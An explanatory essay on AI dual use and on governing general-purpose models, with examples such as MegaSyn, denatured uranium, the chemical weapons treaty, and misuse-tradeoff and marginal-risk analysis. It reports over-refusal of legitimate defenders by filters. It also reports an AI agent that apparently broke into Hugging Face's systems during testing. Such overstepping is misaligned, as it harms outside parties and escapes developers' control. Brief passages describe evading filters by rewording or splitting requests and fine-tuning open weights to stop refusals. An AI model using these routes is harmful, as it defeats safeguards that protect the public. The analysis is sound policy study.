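# Can AI's harms be separated from its benefits, and can its risks be governed without banning its uses?

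## General-purpose models and the meaning of dual use

A general-purpose AI model is one trained on broad data that can do many different tasks, including some its developer did not plan for. The chatbots and software agents on sale in 2026 run on such models. The same model can explain a blood test to a patient, help a chemist plan an experiment, and find a flaw in a program, which the user might then repair or exploit. Governments and companies want these models to help with repairs but not with break-ins. Whether that is possible depends partly on how the models work and partly on what "dual use" means. The term began in export control, and biologists and philosophers later broadened it.

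### How one model comes to do many things

Most of the models in question are large language models. Such a model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for a given input. The parameters start out random. During training, the developer's software feeds in web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code, has the model predict the next fragment of text, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct fragment more probable. The errors shrink over an enormous number of repetitions. Predicting the next line of a chemistry paper takes some knowledge of chemistry, and predicting the next line of a program takes some knowledge of programming, so the model learns both without anyone writing a separate module for either.

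Later training builds on this. People write sample answers or rank the model's attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters towards the answers they prefer. In mathematics and programming, where software can check results, the model tries a problem many times and the developer reinforces the attempts that succeed. This training turns a text predictor into a system that follows instructions, uses tools and works through long tasks. The developer also trains the model to refuse certain requests at this stage, but this can leave the capability in place, so a model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one. Capability means what a model is able to do, whether or not anyone asks for it or permits it.

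A general-purpose model uses the same parameters for all its tasks. Whether a question is about vaccines or poisons, only the input text is different. Ordinary training does not sort what the model learns into separate, labelled parts. Much of it would be hard to label anyway, because skills such as reading a technical paper, keeping track of a long plan and spotting the step that failed are useful in nearly any project, good or bad.

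A model's risks and benefits also depend on who holds its parameters. Some companies keep them on their own servers and sell access, which lets them inspect a request, block an answer or close an account. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a smaller AI system that screens requests to the company's model Claude Fable 5 and sends biology requests that could help someone make a weapon to a less capable model. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the parameters, and anyone can download, run and alter them. A hospital can then use the model without sending patient records to an outside company, and a researcher can study its inner workings. But someone else can train the model to stop refusing requests, usually with far less computing power than the original training took. The developer does not see this happen and cannot recall the copies.

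### Two senses of dual use

The older sense of dual use comes from export control, where the term described civilian goods that an army could also use. European Union law still uses it this way. The 2021 regulation (quoted in Hähnel, 2024, *Conceptualizing dual use*) covers items, including software and technology, that can serve both civil and military purposes, and officials apply it using a list. Hähnel, a philosopher, argues that no such list can be complete, that the reasons for including an item are often obscure, and that knives and computers would qualify if potential for harm were enough. When Hähnel wrote, the EU's list did not yet include AI technologies.

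Biologists and bioethicists gave the term its newer sense, which contrasts beneficial ends with harmful ones. The US National Research Council's 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, did much to establish this sense. According to *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (2014), the report departed from policies aimed at the spread of technologies and materials by locating the concern in research itself. Miller and Selgelid (2007) wrote in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences* that the same piece of research sometimes has the potential for harm as well as for good, a formulation that later writers often quote. Their leading example is an Australian experiment, published in 2001, in which scientists trying to develop an infectious contraceptive to control plagues of mice accidentally made a mousepox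 virus that killed even vaccinated mice. People feared that somebody might do the same with smallpox.

The two senses of dual use overlap but are not the same. Miller and Selgelid point out that some military purposes are good, such as research in a just war on how to protect people against an enemy's pathogen. They also note that some civilian purposes are harmful, as when a drug supplier releases a pathogen to sell the cure. The newer sense is more useful for AI, because fraud or an attack on a hospital's computers need not involve the military.

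A thing or a piece of knowledge is dual use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, reserves the term "dual-use problem" for the situation of someone deciding whether to create or spread knowledge that people could use well or badly, when the risk of bad use is high enough to make it unclear whether going ahead is permissible. The publisher of a chemistry textbook does not normally face this problem, even though the textbook is dual use.

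In *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"*, Forge (2009) says that research, technologies and artefacts can all be dual use. A technology, for Forge, is the knowledge of how to make something or carry out a process. One example is the technique for spraying bacteria on gypsy moths, which would also work with a pathogen. Farmers use ammonium nitrate, an artefact, as fertiliser, but bomb-makers use it too, so Australia and Saudi Arabia regulate its supply. Skills can also be dual use. Hähnel stresses tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and cannot easily write down, and which is hard to control by almost any means. Unlike a library, a model that can carry out a task, or correct a beginner's attempt at it, supplies something close to this knowledge.

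Taken literally, the definition covers nearly everything, because even scissors can be used to stab someone. Forge therefore counts an item as dual use only if weapons are not its main purpose and there is either a high enough risk that it will be used to design or produce a weapon, or a great enough threat that it will be used in an improvised one. Whether an item is dual use then depends on time and place. Scissors are dual use between airport security and the exit from baggage reclaim, but not before or after. This is a sensible guide to what deserves control, but it applies imperfectly to AI. It covers only weapons, so it leaves out fraud, and it relies on estimates of threat that are hard to make when capabilities are new. Forge also observes that a government that fails to stop one sale of a dangerous substance can still stop the next, but knowledge of how to make a weapon cannot be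 taken back once it has spread. This observation applies better to AI, because published parameters cannot be taken back either.

An AI system is general-purpose if it can do many different tasks, and dual use if what it does can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A general-purpose model is almost certain to be dual use, since some of its tasks will help somebody do harm, but a program that does only one task can also be dual use.

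Dual use also differs from having side effects. When a doctor prescribes an antibiotic that cures an infection but damages the patient's hearing, the same act causes both results. Philosophers discuss such cases under the doctrine of double effect, which can permit an act with a foreseen bad result if, among other conditions, the agent does not intend that result and the good is proportionate to it. Hähnel finds that this doctrine only partly fits dual use. In a typical dual-use case, another person's decision leads to the harm, and the original agent has to judge whether to continue enabling it. A supplier can at least try to prevent that harm by keeping the item away from people who would abuse it, but this doesn't prevent side effects, which occur even when people use a product correctly.

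### A drug-discovery program, a vaccine and a snake venom

The American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals designed MegaSyn, a program that proposes new drug molecules, to reward predicted activity against a disease and penalise predicted toxicity. A Swiss government laboratory invited the company to speak at a conference on how new technology might affect the chemical and biological weapons treaties. The researchers, who had never considered misuse of their work, prepared by reversing the toxicity score, so that the program rewarded toxicity as well as activity. According to the 2022 account reproduced in Ekins's *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, the program ran on an in-house server and in under six hours generated 40,000 molecules that scored within the chosen threshold. They included known chemical warfare agents and many new molecules that the software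 predicted to be more toxic than those agents.

The figure of 40,000 has been widely repeated, often without the word "predicted". King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), an announcement from a co-author's university, calls the molecules "highly toxic", though it also makes clear that nobody produced any of them. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026), a review of computational drug design, rates the cost of generating a molecule as negligible beside the cost of evaluating it. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how near anyone came to a weapon, but much better evidence of how little separates the program's two uses. To avoid poisons, MegaSyn needs an estimate of which molecules are poisonous, and anyone who has that estimate can use it to search for poisons instead. Removing the estimate would have made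 the program worse at finding safe medicines.

Anthropic gives live vaccines as one of two examples of how hard it is to tell good biology from bad. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, usually in a weakened form. Forge would class samples of anthrax or smallpox as dangerous materials with no good use, which need guarding but raise almost no dual-use question. For vaccines, it makes more sense to consider the activity than the sample. Growing a pathogen can be a step towards either a vaccine or an attack, and a request for help with it may look the same in both cases.

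The other example is captopril, a medicine for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it after isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. The harm and the benefit both come from lowering blood pressure, and the dose and the person's condition determine which one results. Regulators therefore could not separate poison from treatment with a rule based on what a substance does to the body.

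### Denatured uranium and forbidden purposes

People have tried to draw this kind of line before. In 1946 a panel under Dean Acheson, then US Undersecretary of State, and David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, looked for a way to let countries have atomic energy without atomic bombs. J. Robert Oppenheimer was the main author of its report. The panel did not believe that inspectors could police national plants, because a reactor that produces power can also produce plutonium, so it proposed sorting activities into two groups. An international authority would own the dangerous ones, from uranium mining to plutonium production, and nations and private firms could pursue the safe ones freely. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, in the chapter reproduced by Atomic Archive, describes safe activities as those that, with a minimum of supervision, are physically incapable of contributing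 to a weapon, whatever the operator intends.

The panel hoped to enlarge the safe group by "denaturing", which meant adding a chemically identical isotope to the explosive material. The mixture would still fuel a reactor but could not readily be made into a bomb. This is the closest historical precedent for the idea of an AI model with the dangerous part removed.

Twelve days after the report appeared, twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer, issued a correction about denaturing through the State Department's press release on *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). They wrote that controls based on denaturing alone could not provide adequate safety, because a country could remove the added isotope in a separation plant. They estimated that building such a plant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take between one and three years,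 but warned that it would be unwise to count on even one year if a hidden plant already existed. Nuclear Policy 101's *Lecture 5 Part 1* (2021) adds that several of the advisers already knew that better weapon designs might get round denaturing in the case of plutonium, and that tests in the late 1940s proved those designs.

So denaturing gained time, but how much was uncertain. The panel had warned that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed". It had also admitted that only the dangerous plants could make fuel for the safe reactors, and that every kilowatt generated in a safe reactor would require about one more from a dangerous one. The plan for international ownership failed when the Soviet Union refused it.

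The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, took another route. Too many useful industrial chemicals are poisonous for a ban on poisons to work. In the treaty text published by the OPCW, the organisation that implements the convention, a toxic chemical or an ingredient for one counts as a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities are consistent with that purpose. Industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and domestic riot control are all permitted. This rule, which bans by purpose rather than by substance, is called the general purpose criterion (the name has nothing to do with general-purpose AI). The treaty also lists chemicals, but the lists determine what inspectors verify and do not limit the ban. If someone made one of MegaSyn's new molecules as a weapon, the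 ban would cover any amount of it, even though it appeared on no list.

The second condition exists because people can lie about their purposes. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a commentary from India's national authority for the convention, describes the test of types and quantities as protection against abuse of the test of intent. If a firm says it does medical research, an inspector who finds tonnes of a nerve-agent ingredient in its warehouse has evidence against that claim. AI has no obvious equivalent to such quantities, because asking a model a question leaves no stockpile, and one good answer may be all a user needs. A company that runs its own model can at least infer a purpose from its record of requests, but the publisher of an open-weight model has no such record.

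### How AI compares with other dual-use technologies

Almost all technology is dual use to some degree, so the label alone predicts little about whether a given technology can be controlled. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two variables to explain when states manage to agree on limits. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a military use from a civilian one, and integration is how widely the technology has spread through the civilian economy and the armed forces. When uses are hard to distinguish, inspectors must look closely to detect a violation. When integration is high, close inspection exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement, so states resist it. Agreement is therefore hardest when a technology's uses are hard to distinguish and it is highly integrated. In less difficult cases, states have reached agreements on many weapons with civilian counterparts,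 including rockets and aircraft.

AI does badly on both distinguishability and integration. A model's parameters are the same numbers whether a hospital or a weapons laboratory runs them. Uses are easier to distinguish further downstream, such as when a model is built into a drone's targeting system. Integration is high and still rising. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023) describes AI as an enabler that people can easily add to civilian or military technology. It also observes that commercial firms make most of the interesting advances, whereas satellite navigation began in defence. Vaynman and Volpe were writing about treaties, but a company that screens requests to its model faces a similar difficulty. It has to distinguish between uses on very little evidence, and each mistake affects someone who relies on the model for ordinary work.

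### Misuse, accidents and harm from intended use

AI can cause harm even when no user is hostile. Misuse is the intentional use of AI to cause harm, as when a criminal has a model write the messages for a fraud. An accident is unintended harm caused by an error or a failure, as when a medical chatbot gives the wrong dose or an agent deletes a company's files while tidying them. Harm from intended use occurs when the system works and the customer uses it as the seller intended. An employer's hiring software may work as specified and still shut out qualified people, and a companion chatbot may hold a lonely user's attention so well that it harms them.

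A remedy for one of these can leave the others untouched or make them worse. Vetting users keeps out some criminals but doesn't prevent accidents. Making a model more reliable prevents accidents but also makes the model more useful to criminals. Neither step helps much when the harm comes from the intended use, because there is no criminal to exclude or malfunction to fix.

The first question is whether AI's harms can be separated from its benefits, at the level of the model, the request, the user or the kind of system that developers build. There is a serious argument that they cannot, because both rest on the same capabilities. The second is whether governments and companies, which already write rules for particular uses and for the models themselves, can govern AI's risks without banning its uses.

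## The argument that harm and benefit cannot be separated

The inseparability argument concludes that nobody can prevent the harm a general-purpose model makes possible without also giving up the benefit. People usually state it as an analogy or a single sentence, but it needs five premises:

1. Harmful and beneficial tasks draw on the same capabilities.
2. Removing a capability from the model therefore removes both the harm and the benefit.
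3. The supplier cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones by their content.
4. The supplier cannot tell harmful users from harmless ones.
5. Nothing outside the model can stop the harm.

Conclusion: preventing the harm means giving up the benefit.

The argument works by elimination. Someone might stop the harm inside the model, at the request, at the user or out in the world, and premises 2 to 5 rule out these options one by one. If none of them works, the only option left is to withhold the model. The argument therefore fails if any one premise is false.

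Premise 1 has the best support. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for software developers, states that the knowledge behind penetration testing (attacking a client's system with permission) and malware analysis can also enable real-world harm. MegaSyn's toxicity score was a similar case in chemistry. The premise is more convincing for broad skills, such as reading code, than for particular facts, such as the growing conditions of one pathogen. A developer might hope to leave out the facts and keep the skills, so premise 2 does not follow automatically from premise 1.

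All five premises must also be about the same harm. Premise 3 is plausible for fraud, because a fraudulent email can look like any other email. Premise 5 is more plausible for an engineered pandemic, where outside defences might come too late. Using fraud to support premise 3 and pandemics to support premise 5 does not establish the conclusion for either harm. How the developer releases the model also affects which premises hold. The publisher of an open-weight model sees neither requests nor users, so premises 3 and 4 are already true of that publisher. The argument then depends on whether the developer can remove the capability and whether outside defences work.

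### A defender and an attacker send the same words

A hospital's security engineer asks a model to find the vulnerabilities in a piece of code. A criminal who has obtained the same code sends the same request, word for word. The supplier wants a rule that answers the engineer and refuses the criminal. No rule that reads only the words can do this:

- A rule that reads only the words gives one verdict, f(w), for each wording w.
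- Both people sent w, so both get f(w), and the rule either serves both or refuses both.

A cleverer filter could not tell the engineer from the criminal, because the words of the request do not contain the information it needs. Refusing requests at random would give both people the same odds. The engineer could add "I work for the hospital", but the criminal could type that too. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request that could lead to either a repair or a break-in, and concedes that restrictions have caused friction for people working in good faith.

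Filters can also make the opposite mistake and treat the same task differently because of its wording. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models two requests for the same actions with different preambles. All three models refused one request and complied with the other. Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the security company Irregular, conclude that a supplier should judge a request by its technical substance and ignore its stated purpose.

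The substance of a request carries some information, because some harmful requests have no legitimate counterpart. Linder and colleagues grade several requests about a private codebase by how much of an attack the model would be carrying out. Looking for syntax errors contributes almost nothing, and looking for common vulnerabilities contributes a little. Writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, contributes meaningfully. If the model also finds targets online and runs the exploit against them, it has done most of the attack. An engineer may well need an exploit to prove that a flaw is real, but hardly ever needs to run one against strangers' machines, so the framework includes an estimate of how often legitimate users make a given request.

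An attacker can split a conspicuous request into ordinary questions, each of which someone else might ask for a harmless reason. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of someone who wants to know how to alter a virus so that it escapes the immune system. That person could instead ask which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise, as any immunology student might. But the attacker has to know enough to divide the problem and combine the answers, and the series of questions leaves a record.

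Something close to the thought experiment happened in July 2026, when an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The company's staff wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried commercial models, but the requests contained real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked them because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

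The block hindered a defender, but it is weaker evidence for premise 3 than it seems. The staff wanted an analysis of commands that had already run, while an attacker would more often want new ones. A filter that took into account the task as well as the alarming text might have allowed the request. Hugging Face itself wrote that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

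The two-line proof applies only to rules based solely on the words of a request, and a supplier can use other information, such as the user's identity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a scheme in which the company's automated filters refuse approved defenders less often than other users, so the same words can get different answers. Criminals can fake an identity or steal an account, but that is harder than typing a false sentence. A supplier that has never asked users for identification has not shown that it cannot tell them apart.

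A supplier can also look at an account's history, since a newcomer who immediately asks for advanced attack techniques looks different from a customer with years of defensive research. The date of a request can matter too. Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use* (2024) suggests that a supplier might refuse to write an exploit for a newly announced flaw but agree once most systems should have installed the fix.

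What people do after a request may reveal a purpose that the request did not. The engineer reports or repairs the flaw, while the criminal has to break into something, and somebody may notice. Charging a fee can also deter some misuse. One cent per message means little to an office worker who writes twenty emails a day, but it may ruin a fraud that depends on sending millions. It would not stop a well-funded attacker who needs a single answer.

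### How strong the claim is

The claim that harm and benefit cannot be separated can mean three things, each of which needs different evidence: that separation is impossible in principle, that no known method achieves it, or that it is possible but has drawbacks.

Showing that harm and benefit cannot be separated even in principle requires a proof, and the available proofs are narrow. If two people send the same request, one for a harmful purpose and one for a harmless one, no filter can tell them apart by the words alone. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no efficient outside filter can recognise every harmful prompt, though it concedes that the model in its proof may behave in a contrived way. Neither result shows that a supplier who knows its customers must fail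 to separate harmful uses from harmless ones, or that a filter must fail against ordinary criminals using ordinary models.

The claim that no known method works rests on a record of failed attempts. Wybitul cites research that found that many techniques meant to make a trained model forget a subject only hid the knowledge. Such evidence can be strong, but it goes out of date when somebody finds a better method.

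The easiest claim to support is that separating harm from benefit has drawbacks, and most practitioners accept it. Irregular calls it "all but impossible" to block all malicious use while allowing all legitimate use. Wybitul thinks verified credentials can resolve the dilemma, but still expects losses of privacy, unequal access and some wrongly blocked requests.

People often show that no measure separates harm from benefit perfectly, then infer that society must either ban the technology or accept everything people do with it. That conclusion requires a stronger claim, that harm and benefit cannot be separated even partly. Suppose that 950 defenders and 50 attackers ask a model to find flaws in some code, while another 5 defenders and 50 attackers ask it to find the flaws and attack strangers' machines. The supplier cannot tell which senders are attackers, but it can refuse only the requests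 to attack. That would turn away half of the 100 attackers and about one in 200 of the 955 defenders.

The attackers might switch to the permitted request and do the rest themselves. The rule's benefit then depends on how much the extra work slows or deters them, which has to be measured rather than deduced. Suppliers also have more than two ways to respond to a request. Irregular lists five: allow it, allow it and monitor, allow it after verification, refuse it and monitor, or refuse it.

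The inference to "ban it or accept it" fails as it stands, but a further premise could support it. If a single successful attack would be intolerable, even a measure that stops 99% of attackers is not enough, which favours a ban. The case for acceptance is stronger if attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere, because partial measures then burden defenders without stopping anyone.

### Opposite camps, the same premise

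People with opposite policies can therefore agree that AI's harmful and beneficial capabilities cannot be separated. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI. Its research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% without an aggressive policy response soon. *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book by two MIRI researchers, grants that such a system could speed up cures for cancer and the diseases of ageing. But it argues that a superintelligence built in haste would kill the same people it might have cured. On this view, the benefit and the danger come from the same system, and vetting its users would not help because it would be dangerous even without a hostile user.

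The page also rejects the idea that humanity must have these benefits now or never, and recommends taking the time to do the job properly. So it claims that nobody can yet build the beneficial system without the danger, which is weaker than claiming that nobody ever could.

Those who oppose restrictions on models often compare AI to a hammer. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026) writes that there is a limit to how safe anyone can make such a tool, and that whether it helps or harms depends more on responsible use than on how it was made. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, applies the comparison to law in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*. The firm points out that the law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer but has no special rules for making hammers. In a July 2026 headline on the website Techdirt,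 Mike Masnick made the inseparability claim by charging that Anthropic opposed a ban on open-weight models but wanted to ban everything that makes them good.

These writers still support some limits on how AI is used. Ng thinks models should refuse requests for clearly criminal acts, and Andreessen Horowitz wants the law to punish harmful uses. The summary of the firm's January 2026 podcast episode, *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, qualifies its position by saying that lawmakers should focus on harmful uses until they better understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people could already do.

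The camps disagree about how bad the worst harm would be and whether anyone could respond to it. Punishing the user works as a policy if courts still exist afterwards, if the threat of prison can deter damage on that scale, and if there was a guilty user. The Hugging Face intrusion may have had no guilty user. Ng writes that OpenAI researchers testing an agent appear to have accidentally let it attack Hugging Face.

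Opponents of restrictions add the premise that wide access helps defenders at least as much as attackers. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued in Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) that attackers already use agents without guardrails and that "defenders need the same capabilities". By early August more than 270 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, had signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that, according to Masnick, the chipmaker Nvidia organised. The signatories admit that releasing parameters carries real risks but reject prohibition because, they argue, defenders need capabilities comparable to attackers'.

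This premise is strongest in software, where a program's owner can find and fix a flaw before attackers do. It is much less obvious in biology, where a defender who learns of a new pathogen still has to develop, make and distribute a vaccine. It does not address MIRI's fear, which is that the system itself will be the danger. MIRI's 90% figure is the judgement of a few people, not a measurement. More evidence that capabilities are hard to split would not settle the dispute, because both sides already believe it.

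### Whether safety is a property of the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept much of the argument up to premise 4 and reject premise 5. In *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they wrote that trying to make a model that nobody can misuse is like trying to make a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

The argument's main example is phishing, in which a fraudster's email tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. The only sure way to stop a model from writing phishing emails would be to have it refuse to write any emails. Disinformation raises the same difficulty, because a propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of the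 news and add the misleading context afterwards.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that giving a model enough context to judge a user's intentions would require extensive access to personal information, which would create new opportunities to steal the data. They would rather put the main defences where attackers use the model's output, for example with email scanners and browser warnings for phishing, or checks on the purchase of materials for biological weapons.

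The essay shows that nobody can certify a model as safe from misuse by examining the model alone. It does not show that every restriction inside a model is futile, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that it does. They make an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. In a footnote, they also consider requests for nude images. A model cannot know whether the person depicted consented, so it can prevent abuse only by refusing all such requests, and they think that refusal is worthwhile. Refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify. The model lacks context in both cases, so the difference is how much benefit is lost by refusing.

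In their biology example, a model would have to refuse all help with bioengineering "to be sure" that it could not assist a terrorist. This is a demanding standard, and a supplier that aimed only to make an attack less likely could refuse far fewer requests.

Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safety measures make sense at the model level and others at the system or deployment level, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Whether a model is safe can't be answered until somebody specifies the users and the setting, but one can still compare models by holding both fixed and asking how much more harm becomes possible when one model replaces another.

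A new model can give a criminal much more help than an older one against the same targets. In the model card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Mythos #2*, Anthropic reports that the model could find previously unknown software flaws with minimal human steering, and in many cases turn them into working exploits. The company called this a "step-change". In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor reported that open models added little risk in the automated detection of software flaws, but substantial risk in the making of intimate images without consent. Their way of comparing risks was reasonable, but their estimate for software was based on the models of that time.

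Narayanan and Kapoor's own recommendations allow for such differences between models. They want outside experts to test what an attacker could do with the most advanced models, so that defenders get early warning. Such tests would be pointless if all models were equally dangerous. Anthropic's response to Mythos Preview drew on both positions. Anthropic's tests showed that the model could do more harm than earlier ones, and the company then restricted access, giving priority to industry and open-source partners who would use the model to secure their systems.

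## Weighing prevented harm against lost benefit

Most restrictions on AI prevent some harm but also reduce some benefits, so it is useful to compare the two. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) proposed a way to do this in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*. They wrote that nearly all attempts to stop bad uses of AI also hinder good ones, which they called the misuse-use tradeoff. Their summary of the paper, *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, gives the example of a language model barred from producing any text about violence. The rule would prevent some harmful text, but it would also stop people from using the model to write or analyse a war novel.

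### The formula

Anderljung and Hazell score a restriction by multiplying two ratios:

- Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average benefit of a use)
- Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses wrongly blocked) × (average effect on the misuses it catches ÷ average effect on the uses it blocks)

The Value Ratio describes the model before any restriction, and equals 1 when the harm from misuse equals the benefit from use. The Targetedness Ratio describes the restriction, and its second half accounts for blocks that achieve little, such as when an attacker rewords a refused request and gets the answer anyway. Multiplying the two ratios gives a score equal to the harm prevented divided by the benefit lost, so a restriction that scores above 1 does more good than harm.

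The paper's equation for the Targetedness Ratio divides the percentage fall in harm by the percentage fall in the value of use, but its prose inverts the fraction. The examples below follow the equation, so a higher score means a better-targeted restriction.

Withdrawing a model stops every use and every misuse, so withdrawal has a Targetedness Ratio of 1. If harm and benefit were completely inseparable, no restriction could do better than 1. The ratio therefore measures how separable they are, and it can take any value, whereas the inseparability argument treats them as either separable or not.

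Both harm and benefit include effects on third parties. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies spent nothing on fighting it. Spam filters make email more useful to everyone, including people who would never have fallen for a fraud. But a company that keeps academics from using its newest model also deprives the public of their scrutiny of it.

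### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A model receives 10 million requests, and one in 100,000 is a misuse. The average misuse does a million times as much harm as the average legitimate use does good. A filter blocks 90% of misuses and 5% of legitimate uses, and blocking a request prevents all the harm or good it would have done.

- Value Ratio: 1/100,000 × 1,000,000 = 10
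- Targetedness Ratio: 90/5 × 1 = 18
- Score: 10 × 18 = 180

The harm the filter prevents is 180 times the benefit it blocks. If the average misuse did only 100 times as much harm as the average use does good, the Value Ratio would fall to 0.001 and the score to 0.018. The same filter would then block about 55 times as much benefit as the harm it prevents, so a filter that makes sense for biological weapons could be unreasonable for insulting poems.

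Even the filter that scores 180 is wrong nearly every time it blocks something. It catches 90 of the 100 misuses, but it also blocks about 500,000 of the other 9,999,900 requests, which makes roughly 5,600 wrong blocks for each real catch. Ordinary requests outnumber misuses so heavily that even a 5% error rate produces far more wrong blocks than catches. The filter is therefore worth having if one misuse does more harm than about 5,600 ordinary requests do good. Cutting the error rate to 0.5% would lower that number to about 560, which is why suppliers work on reducing false positives.

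Real filters can be much less accurate than this invented one. Anderljung and Hazell mention an early OpenAI classifier that caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of other text. It was about three times as likely to flag AI-written text as other text, and they doubted that it was targeted enough.

A high score shows that a restriction is better than no restriction, but not that the restricted model is worth having. If the average use counts as one unit of benefit, the 10 misuses that remain after filtering do 10 million units of harm, while the remaining uses provide about 9.5 million units of benefit. The model still does slightly more harm than good, so withdrawing it would be better than filtering it, even though withdrawal scores only 10. A decision-maker comparing several options needs the difference between harm and benefit as well as the ratio.

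Anderljung and Hazell accept that even a blunt restriction on what a model can do may be justified. They think the case for one is strongest when the harm is severe, when measures at later stages of misuse would not be enough, and when the restriction can be narrow.

### Marginal risk

The worked example assumed that a block stops the attacker completely. If the attacker can get 90% of the help from a search engine or another model, the block removes only 10% of it, so the score falls from 180 to 18. The relevant risk is marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what people could already do without it.

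In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) centred the debate about open-weight models on the risk these models add to what already exists. People had warned that such models could give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Kapoor and colleagues replied that the same information was on the internet, so finding it in a model's answer did not show that the model had made anyone more dangerous. They proposed that any analysis of misuse should identify the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, give evidence of the added risk, consider how easily people could defend against it, and state its assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six incomplete.

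The method did not always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues estimated a high added risk for intimate images made without consent. Such images existed long before open-weight image models, and people had used one Telegram bot to make more than 100,000 of them. But open-weight models could learn a particular person's likeness, and they were much easier for a beginner to use than photo-editing software. Their low estimate for the detection of software flaws rested on their stated assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Claude Mythos Preview has since put that assumption in doubt.

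The idea caught on quickly. By January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be judged this way. The industry's Frontier Model Forum, in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), lists heightened marginal risk among the features that make a danger suitable for a company's safety framework. When OpenAI prepared its open-weight model gpt-oss that summer, it gave more weight than in earlier releases to how much the model would increase malicious capability over existing technology. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that a developer can do little once the parameters are public. In July 2026 Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) justified the release of its Inkling models partly by a finding that they were unlikely to add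 material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The company called such a finding "important but not sufficient" and also considered whether Inkling might make a harmful capability easier to use.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), it is still unclear how much risk open-weight models will add compared with closed ones. Claims of low marginal risk are therefore often made without a proper comparison.

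### The rising baseline

Each release adds to what people can already do, which is the baseline for judging the next release. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company approves any model that makes a biological attack at most 10% more likely to succeed than the best model already available does. Twenty releases in a row could pass this test and together make an attack nearly seven times as likely to succeed as at the start. If the company had instead limited the likelihood of success to twice its starting level, it would have rejected the eighth release.

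Comparing AI models only with one another can hide how much they have all improved, and this may already have happened in biology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological risk. Rival open-weight models did about as well as gpt-oss. By that comparison, the release added little to existing capabilities. But the best models on the test, open and closed, were also within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate of a human expert's score.

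The baseline also moves fast. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If that gap holds, an attack skill that only a closed model has today will be part of the open-weight baseline within a year.

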